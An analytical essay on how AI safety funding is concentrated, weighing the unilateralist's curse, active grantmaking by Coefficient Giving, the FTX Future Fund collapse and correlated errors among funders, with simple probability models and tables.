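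This conflicts somewhat with the case for letting individual experts make unusual bets. A venture capital firm that allows any partner to approve a deal uses the rule that produces the curse. It can accept that risk because the most it can lose on a startup is its investment, whereas a bad grant can do harm to other people that far exceeds the size of the grant. Sah and Stiglitz also noted that such effects on others may strengthen the case for hierarchy.

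In this model, the field most needs a gatekeeper for projects whose harm is both large and hard to see. If a project's true value is −3 and the errors stay the same size, the chance that at least one of five funders approves it is only 0.7%, because almost everyone can see that it is bad. If the typical error also grows to 3, the chance rises to 58%.

That is close to the situation that worried Armstrong (2016) in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. He accepted the argument but thought that institutions already limit the curse in much of ordinary life. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of drug development exist to catch such problems. He thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three groups. People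 have little data on rare disasters, so they rely on different models and reach very different conclusions.

MathiasKB had argued in a post that a dozen people giving out hundreds of millions of dollars would have many blind spots. In the comments in April 2022, Stefan Schubert replied that decentralised funders could support more projects that do net harm, with the risk varying by field. Michael Plant answered the next day that the bad projects dispersed funders would wrongly support should be weighed against the good projects centralised funders would wrongly reject. He didn't think it was obvious which error was larger.

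They disagreed less than it might seem. Schubert had already called the issue a tricky empirical question, and he replied that he had raised the curse because the original post hadn't mentioned it. MathiasKB agreed that the curse was a great argument for central funding in many areas and suggested trying other systems in less hazardous ones. Neither Schubert nor Plant estimated how common harmful projects are, and it's hard to make much more progress on the question without an estimate.

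Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that plenty of things already discourage people from acting alone, including social pressure, punishment and the loss of funding. It says that opponents of a project should point to specific harms instead of a general rule against acting alone.

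Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures. They also suggest that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, and that modern science may have less of this deference. By the same reasoning, if the largest funders already avoid controversial grants, as Habryka claimed of Open Philanthropy, a few donors acting alone might bring the field closer to the right amount of risk.

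### AI safety projects that could do harm

Most failed AI safety grants probably waste money and time but do little other damage. The curse matters for projects that could leave the world worse off. One plausible example is research that makes AI systems more capable as well as safer. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and may speed up the development of systems that nobody yet knows how to control. A training programme can have a similar effect if its graduates build more powerful models.

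Some projects are risky because of what they publish. Researchers testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network may have to write down much of how to do it. Bostrom and colleagues note that disclosure can itself be the harmful act, and one person can do it alone. An experiment with a model trained to deceive or attack could also go wrong if the researchers don't contain the model properly.

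Political work carries a different risk. A clumsy campaign could tie AI safety to one party or make legislators less willing to listen to the next group, and a badly written law can be hard to repeal. The rest of the field may lose much of its credibility, even if the group that ran the campaign loses only one grant.

We can't tell from these examples how common harmful projects are, and people in the field wouldn't agree on a count. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is mostly good won't see the capability research as harmful. In the model, funders share a goal and differ only because of random errors. When funders disagree about the goal itself, a gatekeeper imposes its own view, and there may be no error for it to correct.

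Most of these worries don't apply to a stipend for a theorist or a survey of existing work. One commenter on MathiasKB's post wanted more grantmakers in fields such as global health but not in AI safety or biosecurity. Funders could make a similar distinction within AI safety by reviewing hazardous projects together and leaving the rest to whoever wants to fund them.

### Remedies that don't need a single funder

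Bostrom and colleagues' main solution is a "principle of conformity" rather than putting one person in charge. Under it, people should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They could share their information and reasoning, each demand stronger evidence before acting, or defer to the group through existing rules or a vote.

They discuss a rule under which only the tallest person decides. This removes the bias towards action because only one estimate counts, but it doesn't protect against that person's mistakes. The same is true of a single funder. The following table compares one funder with several ways of using five funders, assuming independent errors of the same size as before.

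| Rule | Chance of funding a project worth −1 | Chance of missing a project worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One funder decides | 16% | 16% |
| Any of five can approve | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any of five can approve, but only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 3% |
| A majority of five must approve | 3% | 3% |

If they set a higher bar, five separate funders will fund fewer bad projects and miss fewer good ones than a single funder, without having to talk to each other. Each only has to ask whether the project would still look good if everyone else had turned it down. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best bar is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, if the true values of projects cluster around zero. A majority vote does better, though it can reject an unusual project whose merits only one expert understands. Both results are weaker if the funders tend to make the same mistakes.

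Funders already share some application materials. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals, as copied on the grant-listing site Granted AI, let applicants give Coefficient permission to pass their materials to other funders. A commenter on MathiasKB's post proposed a central team that would screen out clearly bad projects and let donors choose among the rest. Brendon Wong suggested that funders could agree not to support projects that enough of them considered harmful.

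Getting everyone to comply is difficult. Bostrom and colleagues admit that people may not know who else could act, that discussion takes time, and that well-informed people often still disagree. Sharing the details of a dangerous project can also spread the danger. In one of their examples, five countries vote on a geoengineering project, but one intends to go ahead whatever the result. A newly rich donor could likewise fund projects that a shared screening system had rejected.

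A strict veto would create the opposite problem. If any one of five funders could block a project worth +1, at least one would do so 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse and cite UN Security Council vetoes as an example. A shared screen would probably need to require more than one objection to stop a grant.

Rejecting a project stops it only if nobody else will pay for it, which limits how far supporters of concentration can rely on the reply that a single funder can say no without anyone's agreement. Ivy Mazzola, another commenter, doubted that centralised grantmaking reduced the risk by much, because people with a few connections and an idea in a fashionable area like AI can often find a wealthy donor elsewhere. In the model, if the largest funder rejects a harmful project and four others judge it independently, one of them still approves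 it about half the time.

The largest funder's share of the money makes little difference here if the project is cheap. Coefficient could probably stop a $100 million institute by declining to fund it, but dozens of people could pay for a $50,000 report containing dangerous information. Mazzola proposed that funders tell applicants plainly when they think a project could do harm, and refer them to a specialist who could talk them out of it or help make the project safer.

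## Active and responsive grantmaking

The project a young field most needs may be one that nobody has proposed. To get it, a funder has to work out what is missing, design something to fill the gap and find a person to run it. Grantmakers call this active grantmaking. Responsive grantmaking, which many of the sources call "passive", means choosing among the proposals that arrive.

Active grantmaking is probably the best reason to want one large funder, but it's also where that funder's mistakes would do the most harm.

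### From reviewing proposals to creating organisations

Holden Karnofsky initially favored responsive grantmaking. In *Challenges of passive funding*, a 2013 GiveWell blog post, he described an instinct to be as passive as feasible. He thought a good charity generally knows its field better than a funder does, and he expected a project to go better when the people running it believed in the plan than when they were carrying out a funder's wishes.

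He and his colleagues ran into trouble when they asked large charities about projects that needed money. Some, including the vaccine alliance GAVI, wanted funds they could use freely as opportunities came up. Others listed many broad possibilities and asked which ones GiveWell liked. None had a detailed plan ready, because large organisations wrote each proposal for a particular funder, often with that funder's help.

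So a charity waits for a sign of interest before it writes a plan, and a purely passive funder waits for the plan. Karnofsky had seen GiveWell help break this deadlock by showing interest, without promising any money. After GiveWell published a post about meta-research, the study of how research itself works, a professor offered to write a proposal for a new group. He had long wanted to do so but hadn't known of any funder who would care. Dario Amodei, then an academic and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that GiveWell's tentative interest had spurred him to develop his ideas about improving academic science. That interest helped lead to the creation of Vannevar, a group of scientists who wanted to make research more efficient.

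Karnofsky concluded that a lack of ready projects is poor evidence that a field has enough money. He also noticed that in business, investors may pay for a company's first years, but customers eventually decide whether it survives. In charity, the funder often both provides the starting money and decides whether a project survives, so people deciding what to start are partly guessing what large funders want.

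Two years later, *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 1* (Karnofsky, 2015) placed funders on a spectrum. Near one end are Ashoka and the Skoll Foundation, which look for people with strong ideas of their own. At the other are foundations such as the Kaiser Family Foundation, which moved from making grants to running its own programmes. The spectrum is easier to understand as a set of decisions that pass from the applicant to the funder.

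| What the funder does | Who picks the problem | Who designs the project | Who picks its leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews open applications | Applicant | Applicant | Applicant |
| Reshapes a proposal during review | Applicant | Both | Applicant |
| Publishes a call on a chosen subject | Funder | Applicant | Applicant |
| Recruits a founder for a project it wants | Funder | Funder, then founder | Funder |
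| Runs the work with its own staff | Funder | Funder | Funder |

Karnofsky's rule was that a funder should be active where it has something besides money that its grantees lack. One example was spotting gaps, since a funder may know every organisation working on a problem and can also pay for a new one. Open Philanthropy studied successful, well-funded causes and listed the kinds of organisation they contained, so that it could see which kinds were missing from a newer field. This is a sensible way to begin, but it works best if the new field needs roughly what the older ones needed, and a preparadigmatic field might need something with no precedent.

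Karnofsky also suspected that many organisations want money badly enough to act against their own interests when an opinionated funder pushes them. This concern applies especially to a dominant funder. He wanted Open Philanthropy to help with a grantee's real weaknesses but defer to the grantee when the two simply disagreed. Ideally, Open Philanthropy's staff would be about as involved as board members.

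The Gates Foundation went much further, playing an integral part in creating many of the organisations to which it made major grants, including GAVI. A member of its tobacco team told GiveWell that a funder entering a new area may have to create the partners it needs, and described an anti-tobacco group for which another foundation's programme officer had recruited most of the team.

### How Coefficient creates a project

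Coefficient Giving now works this way in much of AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance and policy team, explained why in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), which he posted as lukeprog. He wrote that most activities that would help the world handle transformative AI had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders weren't getting promising applications. His examples included policy work in neglected countries, better model specifications (documents that set out how an AI system should behave) and missing tools for information security.

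The process, as Muehlhauser has described it, has four steps:

1. Grantmakers study one part of the field, such as information security or public communication, and decide what it most badly lacks.
2. They outline a project or organisation that would fill the gap.
3. They search for someone who could found it and try to persuade that person to take the money. A good candidate may have a job already and no plan to leave it.
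4. They reshape the project around the founder's strengths and views, then help the founder get it going quickly.

In the hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of new projects still needed founders, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. He claimed strong success with the approach so far, and said much of it came from finding people outside Coefficient's immediate networks.

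Muehlhauser says that creating grantees takes far more staff time per dollar than handling applications or renewals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grantmaker works 1,600 hours a year. A renewal takes 40 hours and awards $2 million, while a new project takes 400 hours and awards $5 million. In a year the grantmaker could make 40 renewals totaling $80 million or start four projects totaling $20 million.

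If unspent money does no good, starting projects is the better use of the year only if each dollar spent on them achieves more than four times as much as a dollar spent on renewals, after counting the projects that fail. The threshold is lower if the leftover $60 million can do some good next year, or if someone else would have paid for the renewals. If other funders would cover half of the renewals anyway, the new projects need to achieve only a little over twice as much per dollar. An active funder therefore benefits from having capable responsive funders around it.

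Coefficient's call for AI governance proposals, which the listing *Request for Proposals: AI Governance* describes as open to individuals and organisations worldwide, had a deadline in January 2026. By May, Muehlhauser reported that Coefficient had closed the call to free staff for active grantmaking, though he would have preferred to have enough staff for both. People with unexpected ideas about AI policy therefore have one fewer way to reach the field's largest funder.

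In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened a different route for people who want to start something large. *Project Tailwind* is a public call for founders, supported by talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, direct approaches to candidates, and pitch days and workshops run with other organisations. Coefficient thinks many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects.

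The sums on offer are unusual for philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three stages:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Set up a large organisation under an exceptional team, or expand a proven one |

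Promising candidates write a proposal and then have a short pitch meeting, and Coefficient aims to decide quickly afterward. Founders whose work goes well can ask for more funding after as little as three months.

Tailwind combines active and responsive grantmaking. Coefficient publishes a list of initiatives it wants, but also invites founders to pitch better ideas. It advises them to talk to people already working on the problem before starting a rival organisation, since some may do better to build a team inside an existing organisation. Coefficient doesn't promise to answer every submission. The call is for people ready to give years to a project, so it is a poor substitute for the closed call for someone who only wants six months to write a policy paper.

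### The dispute over SFF and staff time

Scott Alexander was the SFF evaluator who challenged Muehlhauser under the hiring post. He had said in *Open Thread 428* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he would help SFF judge grants in 2026, so he had some stake in the answer.

Muehlhauser had written that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. Alexander didn't see why. Off the top of his head, he named five groups that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study what AI models can do and how they might go wrong; MATS, a training programme; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. SFF's part-time evaluators already fund groups like these, so he argued that either their quick method works and Coefficient could copy it, or it doesn't and SFF should stop.

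Muehlhauser replied the next day that a good group can be short of money for ordinary reasons. He also said that the new staff, at least on his team, would probably spend a majority of their time on strategy and active grantmaking. As far as he knew, almost all of SFF's grants were responses to applications, which need much less time and context.

That resolves Alexander's dilemma for him. A quick method can work well for established groups and still be useless for creating new ones. The SFF evaluator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, says he spent well over the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. Those are useful for judging METR, whose past work anyone can read, but not much help with an organisation that has no staff, plan or founder.

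But Alexander's point about the idle money still holds. Two of Muehlhauser's reasons for unfilled gaps were essentially that Coefficient lacked the staff to look again at groups it already thought well of. Julia Wise, another commenter, noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not on the scale Alexander had in mind. So Coefficient must already have done much of the investigating. It could have shortened the queue without hiring anyone by looking less closely at groups it trusted.

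A commenter called Buhl asked why not lower the standard of rigour instead. Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient, answered in June that as far as he could tell, AI safety grantmakers were already doing less rigorous investigations than a year earlier. By September Coefficient had shortened its investigations. Coefficient Giving reported that, of all the grants above $20 million its global catastrophic risks teams had ever made, most came in that calendar year. Its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an established safety laboratory. So Coefficient went a fair way towards what Alexander wanted, but its leaders still call staff time the main limit on their work.

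Nobody in the exchange showed that projects created by grantmakers do better than the grants they displace. A later comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* called this the key question. The commenter expected active grantmaking to be very hard, had seen no evidence to justify confidence in it, and suggested that ordinary efforts to bring people into the field might be a better use of the money. Someone else named several possible successes but gave no details about them.

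The thread also cast doubt on how fixed the staff shortage is. More than 1,500 people applied for the roles, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted, yet Muehlhauser says Coefficient routinely hires fewer people than it planned to. He defended the high hiring bar by saying that managers' time is scarce too. Several commenters found that hard to reconcile with millions of dollars going unspent, and their objection is reasonable for responsive grantmaking. The high bar is easier to defend for active grantmaking, because a new employee may be choosing what other people spend the next few years building.

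### Why creating projects favours a large funder

Any number of funders can use expert discretion, and they can coordinate if they share their plans, but active grantmaking is harder to divide among them.

To tell that nobody is working on a problem, a grantmaker needs to know what everyone in the field is doing, which is more than it needs to know to compare a proposal with its nearest rivals. A funder that reads plans and reports from most of the field can notice gaps that a donor with five grantees could not see. It may also know that a team quietly tried an idea two years ago and gave up.

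An active grantmaker also has to persuade a founder to leave a good job, and the founder will probably first ask who pays in the third year. Coefficient can promise that funding and offer salaries that compete for top talent. A donor with $500,000 to give can only promise to help look for another funder. Several donors could promise the funding together, but they would have to agree on the gap, the plan and the person before the project had any results to show them.

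Two active funders working separately might also spend months recruiting founders to fill the same gap, or pursue the same founder for different gaps. Muehlhauser admits that the shortage of available founders is another bottleneck, though he thinks grantmakers can find more by searching harder.

This is a stronger link to concentration than anything in the case for expert judgment, but it doesn't require one funder with some 70% of the money. A funder's size reassures a founder, whatever its share of the field. Several of the funders in Manifund's count could afford a $2 million start, and a few could afford much more.

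Funders can also share their knowledge of gaps. Muehlhauser published his list, and its first item was policy work in important but neglected countries. In Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis and Macroscopic invite proposals on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI development safer. They expect to give about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, through an open call with a deadline of 23 October 2026. A smaller funder is thus using a responsive method to address much the same gap that Coefficient gave as a reason for active grantmaking.

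A dominant funder's view of the field is also flawed. If people write proposals for the funder they expect to read them, the proposals the largest funder receives partly reflect its own reputation. A missing proposal might mean that nobody has had the idea, that people with the idea think Coefficient would reject it, or that several people considered it and decided it wouldn't work. The funder may not be able to tell these cases apart, although a clear public statement of interest would be much cheaper than a search for founders in the second case, and recruiting a founder would make things worse in the third.

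### When the strategy is wrong

A responsive funder with a mistaken theory still has to read proposals from people who don't share it, and some of those proposals will be good enough to fund anyway. Suppose a field has two research directions, and only the second will turn out to matter. The funder prefers the first but gets five strong applications in each. It might fund four from the first and two from the second. If it had spent the year recruiting six founders for projects of its own design, all six would probably be working on the first. The second would get nothing, and six people who might have chosen it on their own would be busy with the first for years.

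The mistake can also be hard to detect. Someone who agrees to found a project has usually accepted at least part of the funder's reasoning, so the new organisation is a poor source of criticism of it. Other researchers may move into the same area because the money and jobs are there. When the grant comes up for renewal, the funder that chose the problem, the plan and the founder also judges the result. In doing so, it faces the same difficulties that Coefficient describes to would-be founders: revenue won't show whether they are succeeding, experts in the field disagree about fundamental assumptions, and an avoided catastrophe is nearly impossible to measure.

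In 2013, a reader of GiveWell's post raised a similar objection to the Gates Foundation's record. She argued that its push for smaller schools had been worse than fruitless because it took time and energy that school districts could have used well. She wrote that investors bear the loss when a business idea fails, but a failed charitable idea can leave the people it was meant to help worse off. She gave no evidence for her verdict on the schools. Karnofsky took the general worry seriously, but he pointed to GAVI as a success of the same approach and added that a passive funder can also do harm if it backs an over-aggressive organisation. He wanted to keep active funding as one tool among others.

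That seems right for a foundation with many peers. A school district can turn to other sources of money, including taxes, but a young research field may have none, so it depends much more on its largest funder keeping some money for ideas that don't fit its plan. Coefficient's willingness to let Tailwind founders pitch their own projects helps, as long as it sometimes funds one that its own staff would never have put on the list.

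### Letting other people find the gaps

An ordinary grant application requires the applicant to notice what the field lacks, design a project, and be the right person to run it. Many people are good at only one of these. Active grantmaking moves the first two tasks to the funder, though someone other than the funder could do them.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, is trying this with a programme that began as a set of essays, *The Launch Sequence*, which collects expert proposals for ambitious AI projects in science and security. In a later call, the institute asks for pitches of 200 to 400 words from anyone with a good idea, including people who don't expect to work on it, though it is especially keen on those who do. Its staff help turn each selected pitch into a concrete plan, publish the plan, introduce the author to philanthropic funders and help recruit a leader.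 The institute pays authors $10,000 for published proposals and offers $1,000 bounties for ideas alone.

Atlas Computing, a nonprofit run by Evan Miyazono, treats the same work as a full-time job. It wants to raise money for "field strategists", who would look for problems that fall between existing organisations, define them well enough for someone to start work, and make it easy for the right person to take over. The Launch Sequence can draw on hundreds of people who each know one part of a field, but a full-time strategist is more likely to notice gaps between those parts.

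Either approach weakens the link between active grantmaking and a dominant funder. Once a plan is public, any donor can pay for it, and critics can challenge it before a founder quits a job. Funders would still have to judge whether a particular person could carry it out, but that is closer to the work SFF's evaluators already do.

Handing a plan to a stranger is difficult, though. Buhl, who has done some work at an incubator, thinks that starting one project yourself tends to achieve more than persuading other people to start two, because a vision is hard to convey and talented people are often busy with something just as good. Karnofsky had the same worry in 2013, saying that projects go better under people who believe in the plan. Some gaps in AI safety also shouldn't be published, because a precise description of a security weakness helps attackers as well as defenders. Somebody still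 has to choose which gaps to publish, and if Coefficient were the only funder able to pay for the resulting projects, or if it paid the strategists' salaries, the strategists would soon learn which gaps it liked.

Coefficient Giving has tried delegating more than the search. Its *Request for Proposals: Launchpad Funds* seeks people who could become the "general manager" of an issue area, and new or existing funds willing to take responsibility for a whole problem instead of a niche within it. Successful individuals would do this full-time, and Coefficient would help decide where to house the fund. In AI safety, each manager could form their own view of what a part of the field lacks and act on it. Their independence would depend on whether they could back a project that Coefficient's staff thought was a mistake.

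## The case against: single points of failure and correlated errors

Opponents of concentrated funding can accept that Coefficient Giving has the best grantmakers in the field and still want it to control a smaller share of the money. Even very good grantmakers make mistakes, and committed donors can lose their fortunes or change their minds. When most of a field depends on one funder, no other funder is big enough to make up for its mistakes or replace its money.

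Jack Lewars, the donor adviser, imagines two versions of 2027 in his July 2026 essay, *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*. In the first, Coefficient has doubled in size. In the second, which he prefers, there are two Coefficients of the present size, so the total is the same. He compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer, and wants other funders of similar size without Coefficient shrinking.

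### Who could replace the main funder?

AI safety has many funders, but Lewars thinks a better test of diversity is whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one withdrew. He believes that many of the groups Coefficient and GiveWell support have no such replacement.

In AI safety, other funders might be able to replace Coefficient's support for a single grantee, depending on its size, but not for the whole field at once. Coefficient's latest grant to Epoch AI is worth about $23 million a year. Replacing just over half of that would take about a third of what SFF gave to AI safety in 2025, or a fifth of what Longview gave. Either might manage that for one group. But if Coefficient left AI safety altogether, the other funders in Manifund's count would have to give 3.6 times as much as they did in 2025 to keep total spending level.

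Dependence also affects grantees while the money is still coming in. Lewars has been in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. They have good reason to ask, since one programme officer's uncertain decision can determine whether an organisation survives. Lewars adds that smaller organisations usually follow the dominant funders' assessments, so a mistake by one of these funders can spread well beyond its own grants.

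He also doubts that one funder can handle every size of grant well, since a $100 million grant and a $100,000 seed grant need different amounts of checking and different timetables. His evidence comes from global health, where small organisations have reported long waits for GiveWell while their money was running out. The objection is weaker against Coefficient's AI safety work, because Project Tailwind has separate stages for small and large grants. But Coefficient closed its open call for AI governance proposals to save staff time, which left the kind of gap he would expect.

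The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism, raised related worries in a 2023 post on decentralisation. He estimated that Open Philanthropy provided around 70% of the money for building the movement, which aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He argued that if people think a central body is in charge, they may leave a gap unfilled because they assume someone else is handling it. He also feared that a movement could get stuck with its founders' beliefs, because people who disagree are more likely to leave or never join.

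MacAskill favoured somewhat more decentralisation but was very unsure. He pointed out that, because wealth is so unequal, one or a few donors will probably provide most of the money whatever anyone prefers. This seriously limits Lewars's proposal in practice, since a second Coefficient needs a second donor, or group of donors, with a comparable fortune.

### When the money disappears

MacAskill had been on the team at a large funder, the FTX Future Fund, when it failed. The fund was financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It launched in February 2022 to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* set a target of at least $100 million for that year and said that up to $1 billion was possible in principle.

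By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to archived pages cited in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). People worried about concentration saw it as part of the solution. In April, MathiasKB had praised its regranting programme as a good example of the alternatives the movement should try.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reports that the FTX Future Fund's team resigned and warned that it would be unable to honour many committed grants. An unnamed source in Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* said that about $90 million of promised money would never arrive.

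Korbinian Kettnaker was one of the people waiting for money. He had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October and was counting on a $158,000 grant for his fees and living costs. His college gave him until the end of January to find other funding, and he left on 1 February.

Grantees who had already received their money were also at risk. Under American bankruptcy law, a court could order them to return payments made in the 90 days before the filing. The health charity 1Day Sooner had received $350,000 in August and told Bloomberg News that it had no immediate plans to spend it. About a dozen recipients had contacted one lawyer, who told Howcroft in April 2023 that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand. But FTX had two years from the bankruptcy to make a claim.

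Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but the collapse affected its grants. It expected many more funding requests, and its resources had shrunk along with the price of Meta shares, so it planned to raise its funding bar. It also paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism, and hoped the pause would last about a month, according to *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. It kept its existing promises and still considered urgent requests.

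Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund money. It spent $753,162 on helping individuals move to other work. That figure excludes its grants to affected organisations, which are listed elsewhere, so it doesn't show how much of the lost money Open Philanthropy replaced.

Both sides can cite the Future Fund's collapse. Grantees could apply elsewhere because a second large funder existed. But the Future Fund was the newer source of money that was supposed to make the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy, and adding funders also increases the number that can collapse.

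Suppose each large funder has a 2% chance of collapsing in a given year. With one funder, the field has a 2% chance of losing all its funding. With two equal funders that fail independently, it has a 3.9% chance of losing half and a 0.04% chance of losing all of it. The expected loss is 2% in both cases, so splitting the money helps only if losing everything is more than twice as bad as losing half. It probably is, because a surviving funder can rescue the best groups before their staff leave. The benefit is smaller if both funders' money depends on the same industry, or if a scandal at one funder damages the reputation of groups that never took its money.

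A large funder can also reduce the danger by paying for several years in advance and encouraging grantees to build reserves. A three-year promise is worth little, though, if the donor goes bankrupt in the second year, and even a grant already paid can be at risk if the money came from fraud. Reserves also keep money idle, which is a real drawback in a field that may have little time. A group with a year's spending in the bank has a year to look for another main funder, but it will still have to close if nobody else is large enough.

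### When the donor changes course

A donor can also stop funding a field without having lost its fortune. When Good Ventures withdrew from several areas in 2024, it said in *An update from Good Ventures* that the cuts were less than 10% of any one focus area and didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work. But a cut that is a small share of a large donor's giving can still remove most of a small field's income.

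A commenter on *An update from Good Ventures* listed the areas they knew had been dropped: wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare (including farmed shrimp), digital minds and possibly gene editing. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* reports that Open Philanthropy's grantmakers could no longer fund wild animal welfare because Good Ventures didn't allow it.

According to the opening post of the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, another funder, The Navigation Fund, filled the gap at Wild Animal Initiative through 2026. The Navigation Fund also agreed to sustain the insect welfare work of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, through 2026. Rethink Priorities reported in the thread that its other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding. It had raised some money for research on digital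 sentience but had no long-term commitments.

By October 2025 Good Ventures had become willing to support work on digital minds again, and to consider more right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. That was good for new applicants, but it couldn't bring back a team that had already broken up. Longer grants would help more when a donor withdraws than when it goes bankrupt, because a solvent donor can keep its promises as it leaves. But they would still only give the grantee more time to find another funder.

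This case is a warning about small fields with one main funder, but it doesn't show that AI safety as a whole has suffered. Coefficient's spending on AI safety has grown quickly since then, but it could fall as quickly.

Lewars draws a similar lesson from Warren Buffett, who pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation in 2006 instead of building his own foundation. Many people admired him for putting results before ego. He later excluded the Gates Foundation from his legacy, and in July 2026 he left it out of his mid-year gifts for the first time. Lewars thinks a separate foundation of similar size would have been better, though he doesn't claim that worries about concentration were the main reason Buffett changed his mind.

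### When funders are wrong together

Having several solvent funders doesn't help much if they all make the same mistakes. MathiasKB compared grantmakers to antivirus programs. If two programs each catch 90% of viruses and miss the same ones, using both is no better than using one. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 99%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they catch 94.5%, which is half the improvement.

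MathiasKB thought effective altruism's grantmakers were too similar. They lived in the same places, had similar networks and relied on the same clues, such as an impressive background or a recommendation from someone they knew. They could all turn down an excellent applicant who had neither.

The same thing happens when funders estimate the value of a research direction. Suppose *n* equally large funders each estimate this value, and the field's total spending follows the average. Each funder's error has mean zero and variance *s*², which measures how widely its estimates scatter around the truth. The correlation between any two funders' errors is *r*. When *r* is 0, knowing one funder's error doesn't help you predict another's, and when *r* is 1, they all make the same error.

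The variance of the total error is *ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*². The first part comes from each funder's own error and the second from the overlap between funders. Since the average is the total divided by *n*, its variance is this sum divided by *n*²:

variance of the average error = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Adding funders reduces only the part divided by *n*. The table gives the result as a percentage of one funder's variance.

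| Correlation between errors | 2 funders | 5 funders | 20 funders | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84% | 81% | 80% |

Two funders with unrelated errors do better than any number of funders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, going from one funder to five reduces the standard deviation of the error by only about 8%.

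AI safety's funders are far from equal in size, so we can replace 1/*n* with the sum of the squares of their shares of the money. For Manifund's 2025 figures, this is about 0.54. Even if their errors were uncorrelated, the eight funders that gave money would reduce the variance slightly less than two equal funders would.

We can apply the same method to Lewars's thought experiment, keeping every other funder at its 2025 level. If errors are unrelated, the variance is 71% of a lone funder's when Coefficient doubles in size and 36% when a second Coefficient is added. If the correlation is 0.8, the figures are 94% and 87%. Adding a second Coefficient is still better, but most of its advantage is gone. More funders therefore do little to reduce the variance if they share staff, advisers and assumptions.

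FTX itself may be an example. Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan all invested in it, though they could afford far more checking than any charity. Each may have found the others' presence reassuring. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down $7.5 million from the Future Fund, and the research organisation MITRE turned down $485,000. Neither told Bloomberg News why, so we can't tell whether they noticed something the investors missed.

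It's hard to know how large *r* is among AI safety funders. Two good funders will often agree because a project is good, so frequent agreement doesn't prove that they share errors. We would need to know which of their joint decisions were wrong, and people in a preparadigmatic field disagree about that. One advantage of correlated errors is that they weaken the unilateralist's curse, because if one funder rejects a harmful project, the others are more likely to reject it too.

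### Can a large funder check itself?

A dominant funder can hedge against its own mistakes by hiring people who disagree with each other, funding its critics and supporting rivals to groups it already funds. MacAskill gives two examples from Open Philanthropy's past. It funded the Global Challenges Project, whose founders thought the Centre for Effective Altruism was doing a poor job with some student groups. It also supported Probably Good, a careers service that its founders set up partly as a competitor to 80,000 Hours.

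These are good examples of a funder tolerating dissent, but the same organisation still decided which dissent to pay for. Lewars thinks people in separate organisations are more likely to reach independent views than the same people in one office. That seems plausible, though a large funder that really let its teams disagree might do better than several foundations that all listened to the same advisers. Even then, internal hedging would not protect against a bankruptcy or a donor's decision to ban a whole subject.

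It would also be difficult for the funder to learn from its rejections. Suppose it turns down 100 similar projects because it gives each a 40% chance of success. If nobody else funds them, it will never find out whether 40% was right. If another funder backs 20 and 14 succeed, the first should probably reconsider, because 20 typical projects would do that well less than 1% of the time if the estimate was right. The other funder may have picked the best 20, though, so the estimate could still be right for the group as a whole. A large funder could get similar evidence by funding a random sample of its own close rejections, but it would have to be willing to fund projects it expected to fail.

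Supporters of concentration can also point out that scattered donors follow fashions. They read the same articles, ask the same friends for advice and copy donors they admire. A hundred donors who made their money at one AI company might have quite similar opinions. If so, *r* could be higher among them than among a few specialists who have had time to develop their own views.

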